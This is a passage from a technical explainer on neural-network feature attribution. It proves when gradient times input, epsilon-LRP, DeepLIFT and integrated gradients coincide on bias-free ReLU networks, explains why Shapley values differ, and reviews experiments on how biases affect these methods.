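Biases break the equality by making neurons active on the baseline or by shifting their thresholds. In the small network above, the score is 2 at the zero baseline and 4 at (1, 1). DeepLIFT gives (13/3, −7/3), which sums to the 2-point change in score, while epsilon-LRP gives (5, −2).

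Leaving the bias out of LRP's denominator sometimes makes it match DeepLIFT again. For a neuron with bias $b$ whose inputs are all zero on the baseline, DeepLIFT's factor is $(f(z) - f(b))/(z - b)$ and the modified rule's is $f(z)/(z - b)$. These are equal if $f(b) = 0$, which for ReLU means that the bias is zero or negative. If every bias in a ReLU network is zero or negative, every neuron outputs zero on the zero baseline, and the two methods agree throughout. This is why the modified rule matched DeepLIFT on both of Sundararajan and colleagues' networks but not on the single neuron with a bias of +1.

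Shrikumar and colleagues give an example where the difference between DeepLIFT and epsilon-LRP matters. They trained a network to recognise DNA sequences that contain both GATA and CAGATG, using leaky ReLUs with learned slopes. For these activations, gradient times input equals epsilon-LRP. On the sequence they display, gradient times input missed GATA, while DeepLIFT gave large attributions to both patterns. Shrikumar and colleagues explain DeepLIFT's better results by the network's biases, which are rarely zero after training.

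## Proofs for homogeneous functions measured from a zero baseline, and why Shapley values stay apart

On a ReLU network without biases, gradient times input, epsilon-LRP and DeepLIFT from a zero baseline give the same attributions, as shown earlier with the modified chain rule. Integrated gradients from zero also matches them, because multiplying every feature by a positive number multiplies the network's output by the same number, which keeps the gradient constant along the line from zero to the input. This argument doesn't depend on the network's layers. Shapley values also depend on the outputs for inputs where some features are set to zero and the rest keep their values, and the scaling property determines little about those outputs.

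### Euler's theorem and integrated gradients

A function $F$ is positively homogeneous of degree $k$ if, for every positive number $\alpha$,

$$F(\alpha x) = \alpha^k F(x).$$

The neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a + b)$ has degree 1, the product $ab$ has degree 2 and $(a+b)^3$ has degree 3. A function of degree 1 can be curved, as $\sqrt{ab}$ is for positive features.

Differentiating both sides with respect to $x_i$ and dividing by $\alpha$ shows how the derivatives scale:

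$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x) = \alpha^{k-1}\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

Differentiating with respect to $\alpha$ instead, and then setting $\alpha = 1$, gives Euler's theorem:

$$\sum_i x_i\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x) = k\,F(x).$$

*Early Directional Convergence in Deep Homogeneous Neural Networks for Small Initializations* (2024) states the two results together as a lemma.

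The line from zero to $x$ consists of the points $\alpha x$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so the first result turns integrated gradients into an integral of a power of $\alpha$. This is how Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove their Proposition 3.2:

$$\phi_i = x_i \int_0^1 \alpha^{k-1}\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x)\, d\alpha = \frac{1}{k}\, x_i\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

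If $F$ is homogeneous of degree $k$, integrated gradients from zero equals gradient times input divided by $k$. The sums of the attributions confirm this factor. Gradient times input sums to $kF(x)$ by Euler's theorem, while integrated gradients must sum to $F(x) - F(0) = F(x)$. For degree 1 the two methods are identical.

Hesse and colleagues state the result for $k \ge 1$, but the integral is finite for any positive $k$. For example, $\sqrt{a}$ has $k = 1/2$. At $a = 4$, gradient times input is 1, and dividing by $k$ gives 2, the whole output.

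The proof still holds for functions with kinks. If the derivatives exist at $x$, they also exist at $\alpha x$ for every $\alpha > 0$, because the function near $\alpha x$ is a scaled copy of the function near $x$. The line from zero to $x$ therefore never crosses a kink. It can only run along one for its whole length, as the line to $(1, 1)$ does for $\max(a, b)$, and then neither method is defined.

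Conversely, if gradient times input equals integrated gradients from zero at every input, the model must be a function of degree 1 plus a constant. The gradient-times-input attributions must then sum to $f(x) - f(0)$, as integrated gradients do. Along any ray from the origin, with $g(t) = f(tx) - f(0)$, this condition becomes $t\,g'(t) = g(t)$, so $g(t)/t$ is constant. *Homogeneous Artificial Neural Network* (2023) proves a more general equivalence between homogeneity and Euler's identity for functions with kinks, where the identity holds almost everywhere.

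Euler's theorem can also recover a function from its gradient. *Learning Gradients of Homogeneous Functions* (2026) presents networks that output the gradient of a homogeneous function. It recovers the function without integrating, by multiplying each feature by its derivative, dividing by the degree, and summing the results. The terms of this sum are the function's integrated gradients from zero.

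### Which layers keep degree 1

If one step of a network has degree $m$ and the next has degree $k$, their composition has degree $mk$. A chain of steps with degree 1 therefore has degree 1. Hesse and colleagues prove that most components of a standard image network have degree 1 once the biases are removed.

| Step | Degree 1? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum or convolution, no bias | yes | linear |
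| ReLU, leaky ReLU | yes | scaling never changes the sign of the input |
| Average pooling | yes | linear |
| Max or min pooling | yes | scaling keeps the order, so the same value wins |
| Skip connection | yes, around layers of degree 1 | adds two terms of the same degree |
| Bias term | no | a constant doesn't scale |
| Sigmoid, tanh, softplus, GELU | no | curved |
| ReLU capped at 6 | no | the cap doesn't scale |
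| Product of two neurons | no | degree 2 |

If some layers have a degree other than one, gradient times input is still a fixed multiple of integrated gradients, provided every path through the network has the same total degree. That total degree is the multiple. With the activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)^2$, each layer doubles the degree, so a bias-free network with three such layers has degree 8, and gradient times input is eight times integrated gradients. A skip connection around one of these layers adds terms of different degrees, so the relation no longer holds.

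The table covers AlexNet, VGG and a version of ResNet without normalisation layers, all image classifiers with their biases removed. The function is the class score before any softmax.

### Four methods with one answer

The theorem completes the proof that gradient times input, epsilon-LRP with negligible $\epsilon$, DeepLIFT from zero and integrated gradients from zero give the same attributions for a bias-free ReLU network. Ancona and colleagues had proved that these methods agree on linear models, but a bias-free ReLU network is generally not linear, since different inputs activate different neurons.

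The equality also holds for max pooling if DeepLIFT uses the ordinary derivative there, which passes all of the attribution to the largest input. Ancona and colleagues use this convention, following the public DeepLIFT code. In a bias-free network with a zero baseline, every input to the pool starts at 0, so the change in the largest input equals the change in the pool's output.

Consider a network with two layers of ReLUs:

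$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2a + b), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b), \qquad S = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - 3h_2).$$

At (2, 1), $h_1 = 5$, $h_2 = 1$ and $S = 2$. The derivatives of $S$ are $2 - 3 = -1$ and $1 + 3 = 4$, so gradient times input gives (−2, 4). Epsilon-LRP first splits the score into 5 for $h_1$ and −3 for $h_2$. It then splits the 5 into 4 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, and the −3 into −6 for $a$ and 3 for $b$, so the totals are again (−2, 4). All three neurons are active along the whole line from zero, so integrated gradients averages a constant derivative, and each neuron's DeepLIFT multiplier is 1.

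The equality lets a user calculate integrated gradients with a single backward pass. Hesse and colleagues found that the usual approximation needed about 128 gradient calculations to converge on AlexNet. Gradient times input also gains the properties of integrated gradients, including completeness, which gradient times input lacks on networks in general. Hesse and colleagues add the property that halving the input halves every attribution, so an image with half the contrast has the same heat map apart from its scale.

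They build these networks by removing the bias from every layer, which reduced accuracy only slightly in their experiments. The proof still holds if one bias remains, a constant added to the class score. This constant doesn't change the derivative with respect to any feature, and it cancels when DeepLIFT or integrated gradients compares the output with its value at the baseline. The four methods therefore still agree, but their attributions sum to the score minus that constant.

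### Why Shapley values differ

The neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$ has no bias and outputs 1 at (2, 1). The four methods attribute 2 to $a$ and −1 to $b$. For the baseline Shapley value from zero, $a$ adds 2 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, which averages to 1.5. Feature $b$ adds 0 if it joins first, because the output is already at its minimum of 0, and −1 if it joins second, which averages to −0.5.

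On the straight line from zero, $a$ is always twice $b$ and the neuron is always on. The Shapley value also uses the input (0, 1), where the neuron is off. Homogeneity relates the outputs at (2, 1), (4, 2) and (1, 0.5), but not the outputs at (2, 1) and (0, 1).

| Function and input | Output | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ at (2, 1) | 1 | (2, −1) | (2, −1) | (1.5, −0.5) |
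| $\min(a,b)$ at (5, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Two-layer network at (2, 1) | 2 | (−2, 4) | (−2, 4) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| $(a+b)^3$ at (5, 1) | 216 | (540, 108) | (180, 36) | (170, 46) |

In the two-layer network, the methods give $a$ attributions of different signs. The score's derivative with respect to $a$ is −1 at every point on the line from zero, so four methods give $a$ a negative attribution. But at $b = 1$, changing $a$ from 0 to 2 raises the score from 1 to 2, because the score climbs to 3 as $a$ rises to $b$ and then falls only to 2. A user who asks what a small increase in $a$ would do therefore needs the opposite sign from one who asks what removing $a$ would do.

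Shrikumar and colleagues write the minimum as a bias-free network, $a - \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$. DeepLIFT gives the whole output to the smaller feature, which they regard as misleading because both features matter. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between integrated gradients and the Shapley value on this function "somewhat subjective".

In their preprint, Sundararajan and Najmi give Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5 for the minimum of 5 and 1. They may have dropped absent features from the minimum, although their own definition sets absent features to the baseline, which is zero here. If absent features are dropped, $a$ alone gives 5, $b$ alone gives 1 and both together give 1, so the Shapley values are exactly 2.5 and −1.5.

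The cube has degree 3, so gradient times input is three times integrated gradients. Dividing by 3 gives integrated gradients, which still differ from the Shapley values by 10. If the function is also multilinear, like $abc$, dividing by the degree does give the Shapley values.

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) explains how DeepLIFT's rules relate to Shapley values at a single neuron. The Rescale rule treats all of the neuron's inputs as one group, assigns the whole change in output to that group, and divides the change among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. The RevealCancel rule puts positive and negative contributions in separate groups, computes exact Shapley values for the two groups, and then divides each group's value among its members in proportion to their contributions.

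On $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$ each group has one member, so RevealCancel gives the exact Shapley values, (1.5, −0.5). With more features it is only closer. At (2, 1, 1), the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - c)$ has these attributions:

| Method | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| DeepLIFT (RevealCancel) | 1.67 | 0.83 | −0.5 |
| Baseline Shapley | 1.83 | 0.83 | −0.67 |

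More groups would bring the result closer still, but the computation would grow exponentially with their number. In a deep network, chaining the layers adds a second source of error. Chen and colleagues therefore class DeepLIFT as a biased estimator of baseline Shapley values. They cite one study in which Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation, a method that passes uncertainty about the features through the network, had less bias.

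### When all five methods agree

Baseline Shapley values equal the other four at a given input if the network uses the same active neurons for every mixture of that input and zero. A mixture keeps some features at their actual values and sets the others to zero, so $n$ features give $2^n$ mixtures. If all of them lie in one linear region or on its edge, the output at each mixture is the sum of $w_i x_i$ over the features present, with the same weights throughout. Adding feature $i$ to any mixture therefore changes the output by $w_i x_i$, which is also the feature's gradient times input. The condition includes the edge because every weighted sum is 0 at the zero input, which places that input on the edge.

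A bias-free ReLU network satisfies this condition if its inputs and hidden weights are non-negative, because no weighted sum in a hidden layer can then be negative and so no ReLU changes anything. The weights of the final class score can have either sign, since no ReLU follows them. Requiring non-negative inputs and hidden weights is a strong restriction, because it makes the network linear on those inputs. With max pooling, these restrictions still aren't enough, since the largest input to a pool can change from one mixture to the next. For $\max(a, b)$ at (3, 5), gradient times input gives (0, 5) and the Shapley value gives (1.5, 3.5).

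For a single bias-free ReLU neuron, the five methods agree if and only if no two features push the weighted sum in opposite directions. Suppose the neuron is active and feature $i$ has a negative contribution $c_i$. Adding this feature lowers the output by at most $|c_i|$, and doesn't lower it at all if the feature is added first, so its Shapley value is strictly greater than its gradient times input, $c_i$. If the neuron is off and some feature has a positive contribution, that feature's gradient times input is zero but its Shapley value is positive.

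With several neurons, the methods can agree at isolated inputs even when the mixtures of input and baseline lie in different linear regions. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a - b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(2b - a)$ is symmetric in $a$ and $b$, so all five methods give (1, 1) at the input (1, 1), although setting either feature to zero switches one neuron off. But at (1, 0.75), gradient times input gives (1, 0.75) and the Shapley value gives (1.125, 0.625).

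Agreement at every input is a much stronger condition. A bias-free ReLU network can satisfy it only if the network is additive, even when the baseline is always zero. The proof is short for two features.

Take $a$ and $b$ positive. Because the network has degree 1, its output is $pa$ when $b$ is zero and $qb$ when $a$ is zero, for some constants $p$ and $q$. Let

$$h(a, b) = f(a, b) - pa - qb,$$

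which is the part of the output that needs both features. Gradient times input and the Shapley value agree on $pa + qb$, and both methods handle sums term by term, so they agree on $f$ only if they agree on $h$. The Shapley value divides $h$ equally, since neither feature produces any of it alone. Within a linear region $h$ has the form $ua + vb$, and gradient times input gives $ua$ to $a$. Agreement therefore requires

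$$ua = \tfrac12(ua + vb), \quad \text{or} \quad ua = vb,$$

at every point of the region. A region contains points with many different ratios of $a$ to $b$, so $u$ and $v$ must both be zero. This leaves $f = pa + qb$.

The same argument works for the other combinations of signs. The constant $p$ can depend only on the sign of $a$, and $q$ only on the sign of $b$, so $f$ is a function of $a$ plus a function of $b$.

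With three features, the two-feature result implies that $f$ is additive whenever one feature is zero. The remainder $h$ can therefore be nonzero only when all three features are nonzero. The Shapley value gives each feature a third of $h$, and the same comparison as before shows that $h$ is zero. The same argument extends the result to more features.

The proof uses the linear pieces of a ReLU network as well as its degree of homogeneity. The curved function $\sqrt{ab}$ has degree 1 and isn't additive, yet for positive features, gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Shapley value all give half of the output to each feature.

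### Baselines other than zero

The homogeneity theorem requires a baseline of zero. On $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$ at (2, 1), moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (0, 2) makes methods that agreed before disagree. The weighted sum $a - b$ now runs from −2 to 1, so the neuron is on for only the last third of the line from baseline to input.

| Method | $a$ | $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, epsilon-LRP | 2 | −1 | 1 |
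| Gradient times change from baseline | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Baseline Shapley | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

A non-zero baseline has the same effect as a bias. If $u = a$ and $v = b - 2$ are the changes from the baseline, the neuron becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(u - v - 2)$, with a bias of −2 and a baseline of zero. In a larger network, each first-layer neuron gains a bias equal to the weighted sum of its baseline inputs.

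In deeper networks, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT separate too. One of Sundararajan and colleagues' two networks becomes bias-free if its constant 1 becomes a third feature $c$:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(a - c) - \mathrm{ReLU}(b)\big).$$

For the input (3, 1, 1) and an all-zero baseline, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both give (3, −1, −1). With the baseline (0, 0, 1), integrated gradients gives (3/2, −1/2, 0) and DeepLIFT gives (2, −1, 0), as they did when the constant was a bias.

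Attributions can still agree, sometimes only up to a constant factor, when the baseline is not zero. If the baseline is a scaled-down copy of the input, $\beta x$ with $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the line from baseline to input is part of the line from zero to the input, so integrated gradients is $(1 - \beta)$ times gradient times input. If baseline and input lie in the same linear region, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both equal the gradient times the change from the baseline.

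The meaning of a zero baseline depends on how the developers prepared the data. Ancona and colleagues scaled their handwritten digits so that the background is −1 and the strokes are 1, which makes a zero baseline a uniform mid-grey. A user who wants a black baseline must use −1, and the theorem doesn't apply to that baseline even if the network has no biases.

A zero baseline has the advantage of favouring no class in a bias-free classifier. Every class score is 0 at that baseline, so a softmax assigns all classes the same probability. But Hesse and colleagues warn that a zero baseline tends to give small attributions to features with values near zero, which can mislead. A feature that is exactly zero gets no attribution, even if changing it would strongly affect the network's output.

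### The gap that biases cause

A network with biases isn't homogeneous in its features, but it is homogeneous in its features and biases together. If $\alpha$ multiplies both the features and every bias in the network, the first layer's weighted sums grow by a factor of $\alpha$, and so do its outputs. The second layer receives inputs and biases that have all grown by $\alpha$, and the same happens in every layer after it. Applying Euler's theorem to the enlarged list of inputs gives the gap between the output and the summed gradient times input, which equals the relevance that epsilon-LRP assigns to the biases:

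$$f(x) - \sum_i x_i\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j b_j\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}.$$

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) proves this as Proposition 3 by treating each bias as the weight of an extra input fixed at 1.

*Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) also uses this formula, with completeness in the looser sense of adding up to $f(x)$. To compare gradient times input with the change from a zero baseline, we can apply the formula at $x$ and at zero and subtract:

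$$\sum_i x_i\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) - \big[f(x) - f(0)\big] = \sum_j b_j \left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}(0) - \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}(x)\right].$$

Only biases whose gradients differ between zero and the input contribute to this error. The bias of the class score always has gradient 1, so it can stay in the network.

The gap measures an error in the total, so it can be zero when the individual attributions are wrong. One example is the additive network

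$$f(a, b) = a + 3b + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a - 1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b - 1).$$

When both features exceed 1, its gradient is (3, 1) and its two biases contribute −2 and 2, which cancel. Gradient times input therefore has the correct total, but it doesn't match integrated gradients:

| Input | Output | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | (4.5, 1.5) | (2.5, 3.5) |
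| (2, 2) | 8 | (6, 2) | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | 16 | (12, 4) | (10, 6) |

The integrated gradients in this table match those in an example by Srinivas and Fleuret. Their function jumps to zero when only one feature exceeds 1, so no ReLU network could compute it exactly. They find the attributions counterintuitive because the more important feature changes from $b$ to $a$ along the diagonal while the gradient stays the same. This can't happen in a bias-free network, where moving along a ray from zero multiplies every attribution by the same number. The example also shows that biases can be harmful even when the output is zero at the zero baseline, a condition users sometimes check.

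Srinivas and Fleuret use their example to support an impossibility result. For piecewise linear models in general, no map with one number per feature can both be constant within each linear region and determine the output when combined with the input. With $n$ features, the model in each linear region is described by $n + 1$ numbers, which are $n$ weights and a constant. In their proof, they name bias-free ReLU networks as an exception, because the constant is always zero and the gradient multiplied by the input gives the output.

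For other networks, Srinivas and Fleuret propose reporting the bias terms alongside the gradient. On $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the feature's gradient is zero, and the whole output of 1 goes to the outer bias. This accounts for the output without a baseline, but it attributes it to a constant in the network and leaves open whether the feature mattered. In convolutional networks, each bias acts at particular positions in the image, so they can add the bias terms to the heat map. For their published maps, they first take absolute values and rescale each layer, so the numbers no longer sum to the output.

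The formula also extends to curved activations. At a weighted sum $z$, any smooth activation equals its slope times $z$ plus a remainder, $\sigma(z) - z\,\sigma'(z)$, which acts as an implicit bias. The remainder is zero for ReLU, but for tanh at $z = 2$ it is about 0.82, which is most of the neuron's output of 0.96.

Removing only the parameters labelled as biases can therefore leave a gap. Batch normalisation, a layer common in image networks, subtracts a running average stored during training, and this constant counts as a bias too. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that such implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones in practical networks.

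## Experiments on image and tabular networks, with and without bias terms

On a ReLU network without biases, gradient times input provably equals integrated gradients from a zero baseline. Hesse and colleagues trained image classifiers in pairs, one with biases and one without, to measure two things the proof doesn't cover: how far apart the two methods are on a network with biases, and how much accuracy a network loses when trained without them.

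### The same networks trained both ways

They trained every network for 100 passes through ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The table gives their results on the validation images. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct category is among the five the network scores highest.

| Network | Top-5 accuracy, with biases | Top-5 accuracy, without | Difference between methods, with biases | Difference between methods, without |
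|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 variant | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The last two columns compare gradient times input with integrated gradients from zero. For each feature of each image, Hesse and colleagues calculated

$$\frac{|\text{integrated gradients} - \text{gradient times input}|}{|\text{integrated gradients}|}$$

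and then averaged over all features and images. On the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a + b - 1)$, where the two methods gave (4/3, 2/3) and (2, 1), the difference is 50%. A blank map, with an attribution of zero for every pixel, would score exactly 100%. By this measure, gradient times input on the ordinary VGG16 is about as far from integrated gradients as a blank map is.

One weakness of the measure is that every pixel counts equally. If a pixel's integrated gradient is 0.001 and its gradient times input is 0.004, it contributes a 300% difference to the average, although neither value would be visible on a heat map. The average also doesn't show whether the two methods rank the pixels differently. Hesse and colleagues show maps for a photograph of a camera, and on the ordinary AlexNet the two methods highlight visibly different areas.

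The last column had to be close to zero because the theorem holds for any weights. Hesse and colleagues attribute the remaining 1.2% and 0.4% to approximating the integral numerically with 128 steps. But the gradient of a bias-free network is the same at every point on the line except zero, so the number of steps should hardly matter. Rounding errors and the gradient that the software assigns at zero are more likely causes.

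The experiment is more informative about ordinary networks. Ancona and colleagues justify the zero baseline partly by observing that a network's output at that baseline is often near zero, even when the network has biases. Given the differences of 79% to 98%, this observation is not good evidence that the biases are harmless.

Removing the bias terms lowered accuracy by 0.67 percentage points for AlexNet, 0.19 for VGG16 and 1.44 for the ResNet. Hesse and colleagues found this surprising, since earlier work had described biases as important for performance. They suggest that a network without biases learns to compensate by averaging over a layer's neurons, but they don't test this. They also advise users to check how much accuracy their own model loses before adopting the change.

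Hesse and colleagues obtained the ResNet result with a variant called Fixup, which has no normalisation layers and relies on specially chosen starting weights to train successfully. The result doesn't apply to an ordinary ResNet-50, because its batch normalisation layers act as biases.

### Three further tests of bias-free networks

The first of these tests reduced the contrast of the validation images by multiplying them by factors below 1. The ordinary AlexNet's accuracy fell sharply, while the bias-free AlexNet's stayed the same. The bias-free result also follows from homogeneity, because multiplying an image by 0.3 multiplies every class score by 0.3, so the highest score remains the highest.

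Hesse and colleagues also tested how well the attributions identify important pixels. In one version, they replaced pixels with those of a blurred copy, starting with the least positive attributions, and recorded how well the score of the correct class held up. On the bias-free AlexNet, gradient times input and integrated gradients both achieved 7.38, while random attributions achieved 3.81. On the ordinary AlexNet, integrated gradients achieved 7.57 and random attributions 3.68. Hesse and colleagues didn't report gradient times input there, so the test doesn't show whether a map that differs from integrated gradients by 79% does worse at this task.

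The third test used tabular data from NHANES I, a US health survey of 13,000 people. Hesse and colleagues trained a small ReLU network to predict from 118 medical attributes whether a person would be alive ten years later. To simulate scarce data, they drew 200 random training sets of 100 people each. Removing the bias terms barely changed the average area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the network separates survivors from those who died.

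They then added a training penalty that pushes the network to concentrate its attributions on few features, which helps when data are scarce. The penalty requires new attributions at every training step, so speed matters. It worked better with gradient times input on the bias-free network than with any other method that needs only one gradient calculation. Expected Gradients, the main competitor, averages integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the data and estimates this average by sampling. It needed about 32 samples to match the bias-free network, and did slightly better with more. On the ResNet-50, 32 samples took about 130 times as long per training step.

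This is indirect evidence about attribution quality, because it measures the trained network's accuracy and not the correctness of the attributions. It does show a practical use for the theorem.

### Taking biases out of a trained network

Removing biases before training does much less damage than removing them afterwards. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* set the biases of many published image classifiers to zero without retraining, and most of the modern ones stopped working. All the networks sensitive to the removal used batch normalisation. The study then produced versions of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 without biases by gradually shrinking the biases while training continued.

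The effect on the heat maps was mixed. For one photograph of a gazelle, the attributions after retraining added up to the class score of 20.2 and matched the animal's position better at every layer. But ResNet-50's best maps didn't improve overall, and removing the biases from VGG-16 changed its maps very little. Attributions can therefore satisfy completeness without locating the object any better.

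Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) are less optimistic about accuracy than Hesse and colleagues, and write in *B-cosification* that bias-free models can perform significantly worse. Normalisation may help explain the difference, since none of the three architectures in the controlled test had normalisation layers, while all the networks that failed in the 2020 study did.

Some researchers keep the biases and measure their contribution. Srinivas and Fleuret mapped the bias terms of a pretrained VGG-16 layer by layer. No single intermediate layer's map outlined the object satisfactorily, but their sum with gradient times input did. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that this sum equals the full output, not the change from a baseline, so comparing it directly with integrated gradients would be misleading.

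### How often the gradient changes along the path

On an ordinary ReLU network, gradient times input and integrated gradients differ because the gradient changes between the baseline and the input. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found a way to locate every change. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum is $q$ at the start of a straight line and $r$ at the end. If the two have opposite signs, the neuron switches at the fraction

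$$\frac{-q}{r - q}$$

of the way along. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a + b - 1)$, the formula gives one third, as in the first worked example. Doing this for every neuron in the first layer cuts the line into pieces. On each piece the layer's output changes at a constant rate, so the same formula finds the switches in the second layer, and so on through the network.

The gradient is constant on each piece, so multiplying it by the change in each feature over that piece and summing the results over all pieces gives integrated gradients exactly. Earlier work had only approximated them on complex networks. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers, but most neurons never switch between active and inactive along a given line, and the algorithm often takes seconds on networks with more than 60,000 neurons.

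Sotoudeh and Thakur applied it to three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They used a black image as the baseline.

| Network | Average number of pieces | Error of the usual approximation | Samples needed for 5% error, left sum | Samples needed for 5% error, trapezoidal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,583 | 24.95% | 137 | 92 |
| Medium | 3,579 | 24.05% | 150 | 92 |
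| Large | 14,065 | 45.34% | 269 | 223 |

A bias-free ReLU network would have a single piece on any line from a zero baseline. But the number of pieces isn't itself a measure of disagreement between methods, since neighbouring pieces can have nearly the same gradient. The sample counts suggest that many do, because a few hundred points were enough to represent thousands of pieces. (The averages for pieces and sample counts exclude images that needed more than 1,000 samples.)

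The third column complicates comparisons between methods. Sotoudeh and Thakur followed the standard advice to add sample points until the attributions sum to about the right total, but the individual attributions were still wrong by 24% to 45%. Errors in different features can cancel, so a correct sum doesn't guarantee correct attributions. Two correct implementations of integrated gradients could therefore disagree by more than many users would expect, and some of the disagreement between integrated gradients and another method may be numerical error.

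The remedy that takes the least computation is the trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each step instead of using only the gradient at the start, as the usual left sum does. It needed fewer samples on average, but did worse for some images.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain much of the difference that Hesse and colleagues measured on ordinary networks. They compared different step counts with 300 steps on AlexNet, found little change beyond 128, and chose 128. However, their networks and images were larger than those for CIFAR-10, so the sample counts above don't apply directly.

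The gradient can also change a lot over short distances. Sotoudeh and Thakur followed lines from a photograph to an adversarial copy, altered slightly so that the network misclassifies it. The gradients along these lines differed from the gradient at the photograph by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist such alterations had as few as a fifth as many linear pieces for the same change in the input. Gradient times input may be closer to integrated gradients on these networks, but Sotoudeh and Thakur didn't compare the two methods.

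### Removing random groups of features

The experiments so far compare attributions with each other. Ancona and colleagues compared them with the effect of removing features, to test how closely attributions on real networks satisfy Sensitivity-n. This property holds when the attributions of any $n$ features add up to the effect of setting those features to zero.

For each input and each group size $n$, they drew 100 random groups of features and calculated the correlation, across groups, between the sum of the attributions and the drop in output. They varied $n$ from one feature to about 80% of the features and averaged the correlations over about 1,000 inputs per dataset. The networks ranged from small classifiers of handwritten digits to Inception V3, a large image classifier that classified 95.9% of the test photographs correctly.

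The simplest case was a classifier of IMDB film reviews. It represented each word by 32 numbers and had one hidden layer of 250 ReLUs. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, epsilon-LRP, DeepLIFT and occlusion all gave equivalent results, with the highest possible correlation for almost every group size. Ancona and colleagues conclude that the network, though correct on 87.3% of reviews, had become nearly linear, so that each word contributed independently of its context.

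An LSTM reached the same accuracy as the other classifier on the same reviews, but the methods no longer agreed. The disagreement must therefore come from how the two networks compute their answers. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and uses gates, which are neurons whose outputs multiply those of other neurons. DeepLIFT isn't complete on products, and on this network it diverged from integrated gradients and gave no meaningful results. On the networks without such products, the two methods were highly correlated. Ancona and colleagues therefore recommend DeepLIFT as a faster substitute for integrated gradients, except on networks with gates.

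On Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods poorly predicted whether a pixel raised or lowered the score. Their maps were noisy, with positive and negative attributions mixed at a fine scale. Occlusion's correlation is perfect for single features, but it fell in every experiment as the groups of features grew. On the simple networks, it remained fairly high for medium-sized groups.

As expected from the proofs, epsilon-LRP matched gradient times input on the ReLU networks and failed on networks with sigmoid or softplus activations. On one small digit classifier with tanh activations, gradient times input was closer to occlusion than the other gradient-based methods were.

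A handwritten zero illustrates why no attribution method is best for every number of pixels removed. On a network with sigmoid activations, integrated gradients gave large attributions to the empty space in the middle of the digit, while occlusion didn't. Ancona and colleagues removed pixels one at a time, starting with the highest attributions. Removing pixels in occlusion's order changed the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the order from integrated gradients had the larger effect. The empty centre seems to matter as a whole, because one bright pixel there makes little difference but many make the digit look less like a zero.

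The correlations can't show that two methods give identical attributions. Multiplying all of a method's attributions by the same positive number doesn't change its correlations, so (2, 1) and (4/3, 2/3) would get the same score. Adding the same amount to every feature's attribution doesn't change them either, because all the groups in a comparison are the same size and their totals rise equally. The test also can't check completeness, which concerns the total over all features, because only one group contains every feature and a correlation needs more than one group.

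High correlations for every group size are evidence that a model is additive, but not necessarily that it is linear. Near-linearity is the better explanation for the shallow reviews classifier because its occlusion and gradient times input attributions agree.

### Shapley values on fitted tabular models

Ancona and colleagues didn't include Shapley values in their test. Feng and colleagues compared baseline Shapley values with integrated gradients on ReLU networks that they had fitted to simulated tabular data. Their additive example showed small differences where the true function has none. They used a second function to test several kinds of interaction:

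$$x_1 + \dots + x_8 + x_1x_2 + 0.5\,x_3x_4^2 + 2\max(x_5, x_6) + 1.5\,|x_7 + x_8|.$$

On the true function, the methods agree on $x_1$ and $x_2$ but not on the other six features. The disagreement on $x_1$ in the fitted networks, described earlier, must therefore come from the fitting. For the other features that Feng and colleagues examined, the methods did not differ much more on the fitted networks than on the true function, so most of that disagreement seems to come from the interactions rather than from the network's approximation of them.

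Feng and colleagues describe the differences as "not excessively big", but the size depends heavily on their set-up. All features lay between −1 and 2, and the baseline was 0.5, so no feature was more than 1.5 from its baseline. For the term $0.5\,x_3x_4^2$, the difference between the two attributions of $x_3$ is

$$\frac{(x_3 - x_3')(x_4 - x_4')^2}{12},$$

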